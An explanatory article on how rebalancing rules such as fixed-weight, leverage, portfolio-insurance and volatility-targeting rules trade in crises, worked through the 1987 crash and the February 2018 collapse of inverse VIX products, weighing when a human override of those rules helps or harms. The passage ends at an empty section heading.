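# Automated Portfolio Rebalancing and Human Override in Liquidity Crises

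## How rebalancing rules trade, and what a human override can do

In automated portfolio rebalancing, a fixed rule, usually in a computer program, determines what a portfolio buys or sells, and how much, when prices, volatility (the size of price swings) or leverage (exposure relative to the investor's own capital) move away from a target. For example, if shares fall relative to bonds, a pension fund that wants 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds has to sell bonds and buy shares to restore those proportions. Hedge funds, exchange-traded funds and robo-advisers (online services that manage savings for ordinary clients) also trade on rules, though their rules differ widely.

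A human override is a person's decision to veto, delay, change or stop a trade that a rebalancing rule would make. The debate over overrides is mostly about liquidity crises, the days or weeks when buyers withdraw and even a modest sale pushes the price down sharply. Critics of automation say that rules deepen the sell-off and that people must be able to stop them. Sceptics of overrides answer that people see the danger late, panic or flee the market, and that many rules buy when prices fall anyway. Whether a particular rule buys or sells as prices fall can be calculated from the rule itself.

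### Which rules buy and which sell

The classic comparison of rebalancing rules, Perold and Sharpe's *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation* (1988), appeared a few months after the stock market crash of October 1987. It defines "dynamic strategies" as explicit rules for rebalancing when asset values change. The most familiar is fixed-weight rebalancing, which returns each asset to a set percentage of the portfolio. In the paper's example, an investor holds $60 in shares and $40 in bills (short-term government debt), and the share market falls by 10%. The shares are now worth $54, or 57.4% of a $94 portfolio. To bring them back to 60%, or $56.40, the investor sells $2.40 of bills and buys $2.40 of shares. A fixed-weight investor therefore sells the asset that has not fallen to buy the one that has. Brookings' *How did COVID-19 disrupt the market for U.S. Treasury debt?* mentions investors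 who sold government bonds in March 2020 to buy depressed shares.

The same steps work for any target. Let A be the investor's capital, L the target exposure as a multiple of that capital, and r the fraction by which the price falls. Before the fall the exposure is LA. Afterwards it is LA(1 − r). The loss, LAr, comes entirely out of the investor's own capital, which shrinks to A(1 − Lr), and the target exposure is L times this smaller sum. The investor therefore has to sell the difference:

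LA(1 − r) − LA(1 − Lr) = L(L − 1)Ar

A negative result means a purchase. With A = 100, r = 10% and L = 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 × (−0.4) × 10 = −2.4, which is the $2.40 purchase above.

A leverage target is a rule that keeps exposure at a set multiple, L, of the investor's own capital. With L = 3, an investor with 100 of capital has 300 of exposure, two thirds of it funded by borrowing or obtained through derivatives. If the position falls 10%, the investor loses 30. Capital drops to 70 and the target exposure to 210, but the position is still worth 270, so the investor sells 60.

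L can also be negative. Cheng and Madhavan (2009), in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds*, derive the same expression for funds that trade on an exchange like shares and promise a positive or negative multiple of an index's daily return. An inverse fund with L = −1 loses money when the index rises. If the index rises by 10% (r = 10%), the fund's short position (what it owes to others) grows from 100 to 110, its capital shrinks from 100 to 90, and it buys back 20. If the index instead falls by 10%, the short position shrinks to 90, the fund's capital grows to 110, and it sells another 20. Funds that bet on a rise and funds that bet on a fall therefore don't cancel each other out, because both trade in the direction the market has just moved.

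Investors trade against the market's direction only when L is between 0 and 1. L(1 − L) is never larger than one quarter, so after a 10% fall, no investor with a fixed share of capital in the market can buy more than 2.5 per 100 of capital, while the triple-leveraged investor sells 60. Absorbing the sales from each dollar of triple-leveraged capital therefore takes 25 dollars of capital in 60/40 portfolios.

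Cheng and Madhavan counted more than 106 leveraged and inverse funds in the United States at the end of January 2009, with about $22 billion in assets. Tuzun (2013) estimates in *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?* that a 1% rise in the broad stock indexes leads such funds to trade $1.04 billion of stock. The trades cluster near the close because their size depends on the day's return.

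These estimates assume that investors neither add nor withdraw money, but in practice they do both. Suppose that clients of the triple-leveraged fund see the 10% fall as a bargain and invest another 20. Capital is then 90 rather than 70, and the target exposure is 270, which the fund already holds, so it sells nothing. Ivanov and Lenkey (2018), in *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?*, studied US share funds from 2006 to 2014 and found that money flowing in and out substantially reduced rebalancing, even in periods of severe stress. For funds open to new money, the actual trade can therefore be considerably smaller than the formula gives.

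### Floors and volatility

Portfolio insurance sells shares as they fall to keep the portfolio above a floor. Perold and Sharpe describe a simple version. The investor picks a floor, calls everything above it the cushion, and holds shares worth m times the cushion. With $100 of assets, a floor of $75 and a multiplier (m) of two, the cushion is $25 and the share position is $50. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $45 and the cushion shrinks to $20. The rule now calls for $40 of shares, so the investor sells $5.

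In general, if e is the risky exposure, a fall of r reduces both the position and the cushion by er, so the target drops by m times er. The sale is the difference, (m − 1)er. The leverage target is the special case in which the floor is zero. Setting m = L and e = LA gives the earlier formula.

The protection depends on the investor being able to sell as the price falls. It fails if the price drops too far before the investor can trade, and Perold and Sharpe put the limit at a fall of 1/m, where m is the multiplier. That is 50% for a multiplier of two and, by the same formula, 20% for a multiplier of five. The first commercial programs used a more complicated method that also sells as prices fall. It imitates a portfolio of bills and call options (rights to buy shares at a set price), and its exposure also depends on how much time remains before an end date.

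A volatility-targeting rule sets exposure equal to capital times the desired volatility divided by the measured volatility, so when measured volatility doubles, exposure halves. An investor with 100 of capital, fully in shares, who sees volatility go from 15% to 30% sells 50 even if the price ends where it began. If the price has also fallen by 10%, the investor's capital, still all in shares, is 90, so the investor sells 45 to reach the new target of 45. A rule that measures volatility over a few days reacts much faster than one that measures it over several months.

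Estimates of the money in these strategies vary. The European Central Bank's *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off* (2020) reported figures of up to $2 trillion worldwide in some form of volatility strategy, including $300 billion in about a hundred "risk parity" funds, a type of multi-asset hedge fund. According to *When calm no longer means safe*, by the asset manager Allianz Global Investors, these investors sharply cut their allocation to shares when volatility jumps, which adds to a sell-off, and return quickly once volatility fades, which helps to end one.

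Perold and Sharpe also point out that an investor who sells as prices fall needs another who buys as prices fall, so doing nothing is the only strategy that everyone could follow at once. If a growing share of investors adopts rules that sell into falling markets, there are too few buyers in down markets at what had seemed fair prices, and markets become more volatile. If a growing share adopts the opposite rules, prices may become too stable and slow to adjust. They expected some self-correction over time, since the less popular strategy earns more and attracts followers, but that process takes longer than an afternoon.

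### How a sale becomes a spiral

Market liquidity is how much investors can trade quickly without moving the price much. *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, tracks it for US government bonds using three measures: the gap between the best buying and selling prices, the quantity on offer at those prices (order book depth), and the price move that goes with each $100 million of net buying or selling (price impact). All three worsened after the US tariff announcement of 2 April 2025. The ten-year yield rose by about 60 basis points (0.6 percentage points) over roughly two days, and depth fell to its lowest since March 2023. Liquidity recovered quickly after the government postponed most of the tariffs on 9 April.

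Price impact links one investor's rule to everyone else's. A first fall in the price triggers sales by rule, the sales push the price down further, and the further fall triggers more sales. Loop gain, written k, is the further price fall caused by the selling that a first fall of one unit triggers. If price impact is linear (twice the sale, twice the move), a first fall of p leads to another of kp, then k²p, and so on, and the total is

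p + kp + k²p + … = p/(1 − k)

provided that k is below one. Take a market in which rule-followers have 100 of capital at L = 3. A 1% fall makes them sell 6. On a calm day, suppose, a sale of 6 lowers the price by 0.2%, so k = 0.2 and any first fall grows to 1.25 times its size. A piece of bad news worth 2% becomes a fall of 2.5%. Then suppose that most of the buyers leave and the same sale of 6 lowers the price by 0.8%. Now k = 0.8, the multiple is 5, and the same news takes the price down by 10%. (The formula treats capital as constant between rounds, so for large falls it is an approximation.)

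Under the same rule, the investors would have sold 6 for each 1% fall on both days. Only the market's capacity to absorb those sales changed, by a factor of four. Changes of that size do occur. An earlier Liberty Street Economics post reported that during March 2020, price impact in several US government bonds reached five to six times its average since the 2008 crisis.

The value of k also affects how much of the price fall an override can still prevent. At k = 0.2, nearly all of the fall has happened after two rounds of selling. At k = 0.8, the price has fallen by 6.7% after four rounds and will fall another 3.3 points without intervention.

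Cheng and Madhavan derive the same multiplier for leveraged funds and note that it applies to every order, whatever its source. An ordinary investor who sells for private reasons on a high-gain day moves the price more than the order alone would. The effect on the market depends on the sum over all rules, weighted by the capital behind each. Fixed-weight investors buy when prices fall, so they enter this sum with a minus sign and lower k.

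Price impact may grow less than proportionally with trade size, in which case the gain falls as selling piles up and the spiral tends to limit itself. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, finds this in a simulation of AI advisers built on the same loop gain. But the spiral could also be worse than the calm-day value of k implies. A 2025 Federal Reserve paper observes that thin order books don't necessarily make trading more expensive in normal times, because investors split large orders into small ones and high-speed traders refill the book quickly. Thin books do, however, raise the probability of a sudden jump in trading costs.

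*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) explains why buyers leave when prices are low. The professional traders who usually step in to buy do so partly with borrowed money. A lender accepts a security as collateral but lends less than its full price, and the trader has to cover the difference, called the margin, with capital. Market liquidity therefore depends on funding liquidity, which is how easily traders can borrow.

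In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a first loss sets off two spirals. In the loss spiral, traders who hold the falling asset lose capital, sell to stay within their limits, and push the price down further. In the margin spiral, lenders see larger price swings and raise margins, so traders must shrink their positions even if they have lost nothing more. Together, the two spirals do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The model's multiplier is an infinite series in which each term is one turn of the loop, as in the formula for k.

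The spiral occurs only if lenders can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news about the asset. If they know that the price is low only because buyers are briefly absent, they can ask for less margin, since they can expect it to recover.

The model also allows for sudden breaks. In one numerical example, the asset is worth 120, and the market can settle either at 120, with plenty of liquidity, or at about 94, with very little. After the traders lose 150, they can't fund a large enough position for the market to settle at 120. A slightly smaller loss might have left the price where it was. A sudden break is rather worse than a smooth rise in k because somebody watching the market would have little warning.

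A single investor experiences the spiral as a margin or collateral call, a demand for cash or securities after a leveraged or derivative position loses value. Suppose the lender to the earlier investor, who had 100 of capital and 300 of shares, requires a margin of 25%. After the 10% fall the shares are worth 270, so the investor needs 67.5 of capital and, with 70, just meets the requirement. Then the lender raises the margin to 30%, as one bank did for certain market-making firms in October 1987. The requirement rises to 81, and the investor must find 11 in cash or sell about 37 of shares, whatever any rebalancing rule prescribes.

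### Where a person can step in

People can interrupt this process in at least four places, and the word "override" often covers all of them.

The narrowest override is an investor's veto, in which a client or portfolio manager refuses a trade that the rule calls for or cancels the order. This takes one seller or buyer out of the market and lowers k only by that investor's share of the total, which is usually tiny. The investor bears the whole risk of keeping the position, while everyone benefits from a slightly steadier price.

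A firm's pause covers all the portfolios it runs on the rule. If the firm is large, the pause can noticeably affect k. But the firm then makes one decision for clients with different debts and cash needs, and some of them may have wanted the sale.

A venue's halt stops trading across an exchange or a whole market, either automatically after a set price fall or by order of officials. It applies to all buyers and sellers, whether people or programs. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it doesn't change the size of the sale the formula requires. The investor at L = 3 who needed to sell 60 before the halt still needs to sell 60 afterwards, unless the price has recovered or new capital has come in.

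The fourth is a central bank backstop, meaning purchases or loans that supply the liquidity the market lacks. The rules can keep trading while the central bank changes the other factor in the loop gain, the price impact of each sale. In March 2020, the US Federal Reserve announced bond purchases "to support the smooth functioning of markets" (quoted in Fleming 2020, *Treasury Market Liquidity and the Federal Reserve during the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Investors and advisers cannot do this. A backstop is a human decision about an automated sell-off, but it is hardly an override in the sense of a person correcting a program, and evidence that backstops work is little help in deciding whether clients should have a veto.

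How easily the investor's veto or the firm's pause can stop a trade also depends on what the system does when nobody acts. Some systems recommend trades and send no order until a person agrees, so a person can veto a trade by doing nothing. Others send the order unless a person prevents it. To stop it, the person has to notice, decide and act before the order reaches the market, which for some programs is a matter of seconds.

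Silence can also be the less cautious choice. If a 60/40 rule recommends buying 2.4 of shares after a 10% fall and the client is too frightened or too busy to answer, the falling market loses a buyer. Overriding that rule therefore raises the loop gain.

### What each side has to show

The argument for override can be laid out as four premises.

1. Some rules sell into falls, and enough money follows them to matter. The formulas settle the first half. The second half is about quantities, and money from new investors or from fixed-weight buyers can offset part of the selling.
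2. Price impact rises in a crisis, so each sale does more damage than it would on an ordinary day.
3. The rule takes no account of this. L(L − 1)Ar contains capital, a target and a price change, and no term for price impact; the order is the same size at k = 0.2 as at k = 0.8. A designer could add such a term, and then the premise would no longer hold for that rule.
4. A person can see what is happening and stop the sale at a bearable cost.

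The fourth matters most, and its cost depends heavily on leverage. The insured investor should sell $5 of shares at a market level of 90. Refusing earns 56 cents on a $100 portfolio if the market returns to 100 and loses 56 cents if it drops to 80, a loss most people could bear. The triple-leveraged investor who refuses to sell 60 has 270 of shares on 70 of capital, which is leverage of almost 3.9. A further fall of 26% would wipe out that capital, compared with 33% after the sale.

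The case against override also has four premises, and it doesn't need all of them to succeed.

1. People see the danger late. The worst of the April 2025 episode lasted about a week from the tariff announcement to the postponement. A committee that waited for a clear reading of the data could easily have suspended its rule just as the market was recovering.
2. Under stress people panic or copy one another. They may sell more than the rule would have sold, or veto purchases that the rule would have made, and if many of them do it on the same day their decisions are as synchronised as any program.
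3. The prospect of a stop makes others sell first. An investor who expects the exit to close after a 10% fall has a reason to leave at 8%. This adds sellers as the limit comes near and raises k at the worst moment. It applies to halts and to any firm known to suspend withdrawals, and much less to a private veto that nobody else can foresee.
4. A leveraged seller may have no alternative except fresh capital or default. A leverage target is the investor's own choice, and the investor can suspend it. A margin call is a contract with a lender. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had prepared for this: it had estimated how far lenders would raise margins under severe stress, and had negotiated loans with the margin fixed for several weeks on many of its positions. In September 1998, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen recount, it could no longer fund those positions all the same, and fourteen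 banks took it over.

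## Portfolio insurance in the crash of October 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31% between the close of trading on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. Most of the loss came on the Monday, when the index fell 22.6%. President Reagan gave a commission chaired by Nicholas Brady sixty days to find out why. The Brady commission's report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) put much of the blame on portfolio insurance.

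By October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in portfolio insurance programs, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. That was only 2% to 3% of the value of all US shares. Pension managers who adopted the strategy typically put more money into shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

### From futures to shares

Most insurers sold index futures rather than their clients' shares. Index futures are contracts, traded mainly in Chicago, whose value follows a share index. They were quicker and cheaper to trade, and several insurers had no authority to trade the shares. An investor who has sold futures gains when the index falls, so selling $10 million of futures protects a portfolio about as well as selling $10 million of shares.

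Index arbitrage carried this selling to New York. The futures price must equal the index when the contract expires, so a trader who finds the futures too cheap can buy them, sell the shares in the index, and keep the difference. Suppose both stand at 300 and the insurers' sales push the futures down to 296. Arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares until the gap closes, perhaps with both at 298. Share prices have now fallen even though the insurers sold no shares, and the insurers' formulas require another sale.

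The typical formula called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, roughly what the simple cushion rule gives with a multiplier of three. Concerns about the danger were public before the crash. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October reporting concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

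### 14 to 20 October

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and interest rates rose. Shares of likely takeover targets also fell after news that morning of a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. Portfolio insurers then sold more each day until Monday. The table gives the Brady commission's figures for their sales. The percentages are shares of the futures sales that the commission could trace to a type of trader, excluding the exchange's own floor traders.

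| Day | Dow, change in points | Futures sold by insurers | Share of futures sales | Shares sold by insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | −95 | $0.5 billion | 14% | no figure |
| Thu 15 October | −57 | $1.0 billion | 19% | $0.3 billion |
| Fri 16 October | −108 | $2.1 billion | 26% | $0.6 billion |
| Mon 19 October | −508 | $4.0 billion | 43% | $1.7 billion |
| Tue 20 October | +102 | $2.8 billion | 38% | $0.7 billion |

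Even so, by Friday evening the insurers had sold less than $4 billion, while their formulas required sales of at least $12 billion with the market down 10%. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday. Over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

On Monday the insurers sold $4 billion of futures and, by the commission's fuller count, just under $2 billion of shares, together about 15% of the $41 billion traded in the two markets. Around 2 p.m. the stock exchange's electronic order system fell so far behind that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. They also stopped buying futures, while the insurers kept selling them, and the futures dropped to 20 points below the index, a gap of nearly 10%. Investors in New York took the gap as a sign that prices would fall further and held off buying. The Dow lost almost 300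 points in the last hour and a quarter.

The commission estimates that the formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode. The sales in the table add up to nearly $14 billion, or about $11 billion after subtracting what the insurers bought. Roughly $9 billion to $19 billion of the sales the formulas called for therefore never happened.

### Why a modest sale can cause a crash

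Only 3% of US shares changed hands during the crash, yet the market lost about $1 trillion in value. This is hard to explain with traditional models, in which investors who think a share is worth 100 should buy it at 95 and stop the fall early. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, explain it with a model in which investors also use the price to judge what a share is worth.

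For example, an investor may value a share at 100 and see it trading at 90. The share is still worth 100 if the sellers are portfolio insurers, but only, say, 85 if they know some bad news. An investor who thinks the two equally likely values the share at 92.5, and so expects to gain 2.5 from buying rather than 10. One who puts the chance of bad news at two thirds values it at 90 and doesn't buy.

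With fewer buyers the price drops further, and the lower price makes bad news seem even more likely. Over some range, a lower price therefore attracts less buying instead of more. The price can't settle in that range, so it jumps to a much lower level, where the shares look cheap even to a pessimist. Gennotte and Leland find that such jumps can happen with relatively little hedging and no significant news. The mistake about who is selling raises the loop gain by increasing price impact when the insurers need it to be low.

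Insurers can help prevent this mistake by announcing their trades in advance, which economists call sunshine trading. If they publish how much they will sell at each price, the investor in the example knows that the sale isn't based on new information, still values the share at 100, and buys. Buyers also have time to raise cash. A formula suits this well because it sets the sales at each price in advance, but an insurer who may override it at any moment can't promise to trade as announced.

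Announcing sales in advance works only if buyers believe the announcement and have the money to buy. Traders who know about a coming sale can also sell ahead of it, as some did in October 1987. The Brady commission describes hedge funds and other professional investors who could work out how much the portfolio insurers still had to sell, and who sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices. Most investors had no such estimate, and Carlson reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, thought this could have made them less interested in buying. The worst arrangement is probably one in which a few professionals know the schedule and everyone else has to guess.

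*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, by Kyle and Obizhaeva, offers a rival explanation that does not depend on a mistake. It measures orders relative to the pace of trading in each market, and by that measure the 1987 sales were large enough to cause a crash. The actual fall was somewhat bigger than their model predicts, perhaps because the insurers sold too fast. If that is right, spreading the sales over more days would have helped even if nobody had announced them.

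### Were the formulas to blame?

Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, but the crash was worldwide. Roll's *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) compared 23 markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20%. The US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency. Several Asian markets began to plunge on 19 October local time, hours before New York opened. Markets with little portfolio insurance also crashed, so it evidently wasn't necessary for a crash.

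The comparison is weaker as a defence of the American insurers, because fear spreads between countries. In *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988) surveyed Japanese institutional investors, found that the fall in US share prices was the main thing on their minds, and concluded that events in the United States were the proximate cause of the crash in Japan. By the time Asian markets opened on the 19th, share prices in New York had already fallen for three days while the insurers sold.

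Roll's evidence does show that people can produce a fall of this size without a formula. Robert Shiller surveyed US investors straight after the crash, and according to Carlson's summary, many said they had reacted more to price movements than to any particular news. Investors who sell because prices are falling follow much the same rule as portfolio insurers, but without a computer. Mutual fund customers did this on a large scale. On the Friday, customers of a few fund groups asked to withdraw $750 million more than those funds had raised by selling shares, and on the Monday one group sold roughly $800 million of shares.

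On Monday, October 19, portfolio insurers did almost nothing but sell, while other investors both bought and sold. In the Brady commission's tables, the insurers sold $1.3 billion more in shares than they bought. Mutual funds' net sales were only $0.2 billion, and pension funds outside the insurance programs bought $0.6 billion more than they sold. In futures, the insurers' net sales were $3.9 billion, and no other group's exceeded about $0.2 billion. The tables leave out small investors, so they don't show how much ordinary people's panic added to the selling.

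In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein estimates that portfolio insurers accounted for perhaps 12% of the dollar change in net sold positions on 19 October, and doubts that this was substantial. He and Leland had co-founded the firm that pioneered the strategy. Official bodies also disagreed with one another. The SEC thought that portfolio insurance had concentrated and accelerated the selling, while the head of the futures regulator said that trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral between insurers and arbitrageurs. The Brady commission described the insurers as amplifying a decline that other factors had started. This seems about right, though nobody can say how far the market would have fallen without them.

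### What people did with their discretion

The best evidence from 1987 for human override is the $9 billion or more of further sales that never happened. The specialists, the dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly in each share on the New York Stock Exchange, began Monday with buying power of at most $3 billion. The further sales would have been at least three times that amount.

Many clients who held on benefited. The Dow closed at 1,738 on Monday and later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, so those who sold near the close got a worse price than those who waited. Rubinstein thinks that cautious programs, with perhaps half the portfolio hedged, probably did better than aggressive ones, and that the hedge already in place mattered more than trading during the crash. No one could have known this at noon on Tuesday, when futures prices implied a Dow of about 1,400.

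It is less clear how much of the shortfall was deliberate, because the commission's totals don't separate clients who decided to wait from insurers who couldn't find buyers. Postponed sales were still due, and the backlog on Friday evening gave other traders a reason to sell ahead of the insurers. Clients who cancelled their sales outright, and said so, would have removed that reason.

One large investor using portfolio insurance stopped selling at around 2 p.m. on Monday, in the middle of the crash, after selling thirteen baskets of shares worth just under $100 million each. The Dow rose from 1,950 to 2,000 by 2.45 p.m. before the final collapse. Arbitrage selling slowed at the same time, so the recovery can't be credited to one seller's decision.

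Tuesday's events are a cleaner test because they came closest to an experiment in switching the rule off. The Chicago futures exchange suspended trading at 12.15 p.m., which cut off most of the insurers, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The insurers' absence was only part of the reason for the rally, however, because the suspension also took the alarming futures price off the screens.

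Shortly after 1 p.m. on Monday, news broke that the SEC's chairman would be interested in discussing a "very temporary" trading halt with the stock exchange. Traders reportedly sold because they feared a closure would lock them into their positions, and the Dow dropped another 100 points by 2 p.m. as rumours circulated. Exchanges later set fixed thresholds for halts so that traders don't have to guess whether officials will stop trading.

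Market makers, the dealers who normally stand ready to buy, used their discretion too. On Monday the specialists bought $486 million of shares on balance, but 30% of those in a sample of 50 large stocks were net sellers. That share rose to 82% on Tuesday. Some dealers in shares traded off the exchanges formally withdrew, and others stopped answering their telephones. These market makers had good reason to protect their own capital, but by pulling back they left the portfolio insurers with fewer buyers.

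Monday's losses set off margin calls in Chicago about ten times the usual size, and the clearinghouse, which settles trades between its members, collected from the losers well before it paid the winners. Banks grew nervous about lending to firms that could repay but didn't have the cash yet. Before the opening on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with whatever liquidity it needed. Its officials also telephoned the big New York banks. According to Carlson, one of these banks, Citicorp, lent securities firms $1.4 billion that day, up from its usual $200–400 million. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* quotes Ben Bernanke's argument that these loans must have been a losing proposition for the banks, since otherwise the Fed wouldn't have had to persuade them.

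The loans kept firms able to pay, but the formulas continued to produce orders. Share prices jumped at the opening, and then the futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and the suspension. The lasting recovery began around 2 p.m., when a series of large companies announced share buybacks. By evening, companies had promised to buy back more than $6 billion of their shares, about as much as the insurers had sold on Monday.

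## Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

Funds that promise a fixed multiple of each day's return have to start every day with the right exposure, so they can't fall far behind their formulas as the portfolio insurers of 1987 did. On Monday 5 February 2018, a small group of such funds that traded volatility rather than shares had to buy a large part of their own market within minutes.

### What the funds held

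The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next month, calculated from the prices of options on the S&P 500. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, so investors bet on it with VIX futures. By 2018, ordinary savers could make these bets through several exchange-traded products. Inverse products sold VIX futures short and gained when volatility fell. Leveraged products bought futures worth more than their capital, typically twice as much, and gained when volatility rose.

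The two best-known inverse products were XIV and SVXY. XIV was a debt note issued by Credit Suisse whose value moved opposite to an index of VIX futures. SVXY is a fund run by ProShares. The main leveraged and inverse products had about $4 billion of assets at the end of 2017, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). Many investors used them for long-term bets on calm markets. Analysts had warned that a jump in volatility could cause these investors large losses, as *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows* reported.

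Both kinds of product have to place the same order under the exposure formula, because L(L − 1) equals 2 whether L is −1 or 2. After a 10% rise in the futures, each has to buy futures worth 20% of its starting capital. Both traded just before 4.15 p.m. New York time, when they published the day's value. Trading much earlier or later would have left a gap between their promised and actual returns.

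About $3 billion was tracking the inverse index at Friday's close. Indexology Blog's *What just happened in VIX and is it over yet* (2018), a post from the company behind the index, calculated that this money alone implied purchases of a little under $6 billion on Monday. XIV lost about 96% that day, so the futures must have risen by about 96%, and the formula gives a similar figure of 2 × $3 billion × 0.96 = $5.8 billion.

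A VIX futures contract is worth $1,000 for each point of its price. At a price of around 17, roughly the VIX's level on the previous Friday, the inverse products had sold about 175,000 contracts, compared with an average of 590,000 open contracts across the whole market in 2017. After futures prices rose 96%, the products had so little capital left that they had to buy back 98% of the contracts they had sold.

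### The afternoon

Strong US wage data had unsettled markets (Maizels, 2018, *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, Bank of England staff blog). The VIX had been rising since the previous Friday, so by Monday afternoon traders knew that both kinds of product would be buying. The BIS sees signs that some traders began bidding up the futures at around 3.30 p.m.

When the stock market closed at 4 p.m., XIV stood at $99, down 14.3% on the day, according to Schaeffer's Research's *Credit Suisse Sets XIV Redemption Date After VIX Spike* (2018). At 4.08 p.m., 115,862 VIX futures, about a quarter of the entire market, traded in one minute at highly inflated prices.

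The inverse products' purchases pushed up futures prices, which increased the total they had to buy. Suppose the futures are up 30% when the products start to trade, so they need to buy $1.8 billion. If their buying takes the rise to 50%, the total becomes $3 billion, and they still have at least $1.2 billion to buy. Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen describe this loop in a 2021 article that CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* summarises. They blame the combination of rebalancing and the products' large share of the futures market, and put investors' losses in XIV and SVXY at around 90%.

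*Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018) gives XIV's value at the end of Monday as $4.22. Credit Suisse's figure for Friday was $108.37, which makes the loss 96%. (BIS gives 84%, probably the drop in the market price in after-hours trading.)

The VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash. The BIS estimates that this rise far exceeded any change in investors' expectations of volatility, and Maizels notes that measures of volatility in currencies and interest rates moved much less. Todorov (2021), in *Passive Funds Affect Prices*, isolates the part of VIX futures prices that fundamentals don't explain and finds that this part is strongly related to rebalancing by exchange-traded funds.

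The effect on shares is harder to establish. Dealers who sold VIX futures to the products hedged by selling S&P 500 futures, and BIS finds that turning points in VIX futures came before those in S&P futures. But the S&P 500 had completed its 4.2% fall by 4 p.m., before the largest purchases. The products may have deepened the fall in the last half hour, when traders were buying VIX futures in anticipation of the products' purchases, but they are unlikely to have caused most of it.

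### Traders who saw the order coming

Anyone could estimate the products' purchases from their published assets and the day's futures prices. According to the theory of sunshine trading, this predictability should have reduced the purchases' effect on prices. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (2026) traces how this argument gained acceptance after early studies found pressure on prices near the close. Later work on US data found that other traders' anticipation and clients' deposits and withdrawals largely neutralised the funds' trades.

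On 5 February, traders who anticipated the products' buying seem to have made the price rise worse. A trader who bought futures at 3.30 p.m. and sold them at 4.08 p.m. supplied contracts that the products needed, but at a price that the earlier buying had helped to raise. The early buying also enlarged the products' order, which grows with the price. Each additional rise of 10% of Friday's futures price added $0.6 billion to what the inverse products had to buy.

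Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, explains when each outcome should occur. In this model, no trader is big enough to move the price alone, and none of them collude. Each buys early because the fund's order will push up the closing price, then sells to the fund. Together, they push the close above the level the news justified. If the loop gain is small, the overshoot is negligible and the traders mostly supply liquidity, but if the gain is large, they profit from an order they helped inflate.

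### What an override could have done

The simple override for a holder of XIV was to sell before the stock market closed, when the price was $99 and the loss was 14%. Twenty minutes later, XIV had lost almost all its value.

The issuers had much less freedom. XIV's terms let Credit Suisse redeem the notes early if they lost 80% or more of the previous day's closing value. Under the pricing supplement of 29 January 2018, which SLCG Economic Consulting quotes, early redemption would follow "if we choose to exercise our right". This clause allowed for human discretion, but only over whether to end the product after the loss.

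On 6 February, Credit Suisse stopped issuing XIV notes and promised holders a cash payment on 21 February (Credit Suisse, 2018). A second notice based the payment on the notes' value on 15 February (Credit Suisse, 2018), and Nasdaq planned to suspend trading after the close that day. The bank said it had suffered no trading losses.

Suppose instead that the manager of an inverse fund had refused to buy. The fund starts with 100 of capital and a short position of 100. If the futures rise 50%, capital falls to 50 and the short position grows to 150. The rule requires the fund to buy back 100, after which the price would have to double to wipe out the remaining capital. Without that trade, a further rise of 33% would wipe it out.

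At Monday's final price, a fund that had refused to trade throughout the rise would have 4 of capital against a short position of 196, so a further rise of about 2% would wipe out its capital. If the futures instead fell back to Friday's price the next day, its capital would return to 100. A fund that had followed the rule would recover only to about 6.

Investors in a note or a fund can lose no more than they put in, so the unbounded part of the loss would have fallen on others. Credit Suisse owed XIV's holders the value set by the index whether or not the bank traded, so skipping the purchase would have risked the bank's own money. In a fund like SVXY, losses beyond the fund's capital would have passed to the firms that guaranteed its futures trades. Those firms demand collateral and would hardly have let a fund carry a position 49 times its capital overnight.

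Refusing the trade might have been a good bet for the holders, who had 4 left to lose and 96 to regain, but it would have been at the expense of whoever stood behind the fund. If all the issuers had refused together, the futures might never have risen so far, but no single issuer could count on the others to refuse.

SVXY survived, but ProShares changed its rule at the end of February 2018, reducing the fund's multiple, L, from −1 to −0.5. This cuts L(L − 1) from 2 to 0.75. For the same capital and the same rise in the futures, the fund now buys 62.5% less, and the futures would have to triple in a day to wipe it out. ProShares also cut the multiple of its leveraged VIX fund from 2 to 1.5, which likewise lowers L(L − 1) from 2 to 0.75.

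### How large the trades are now

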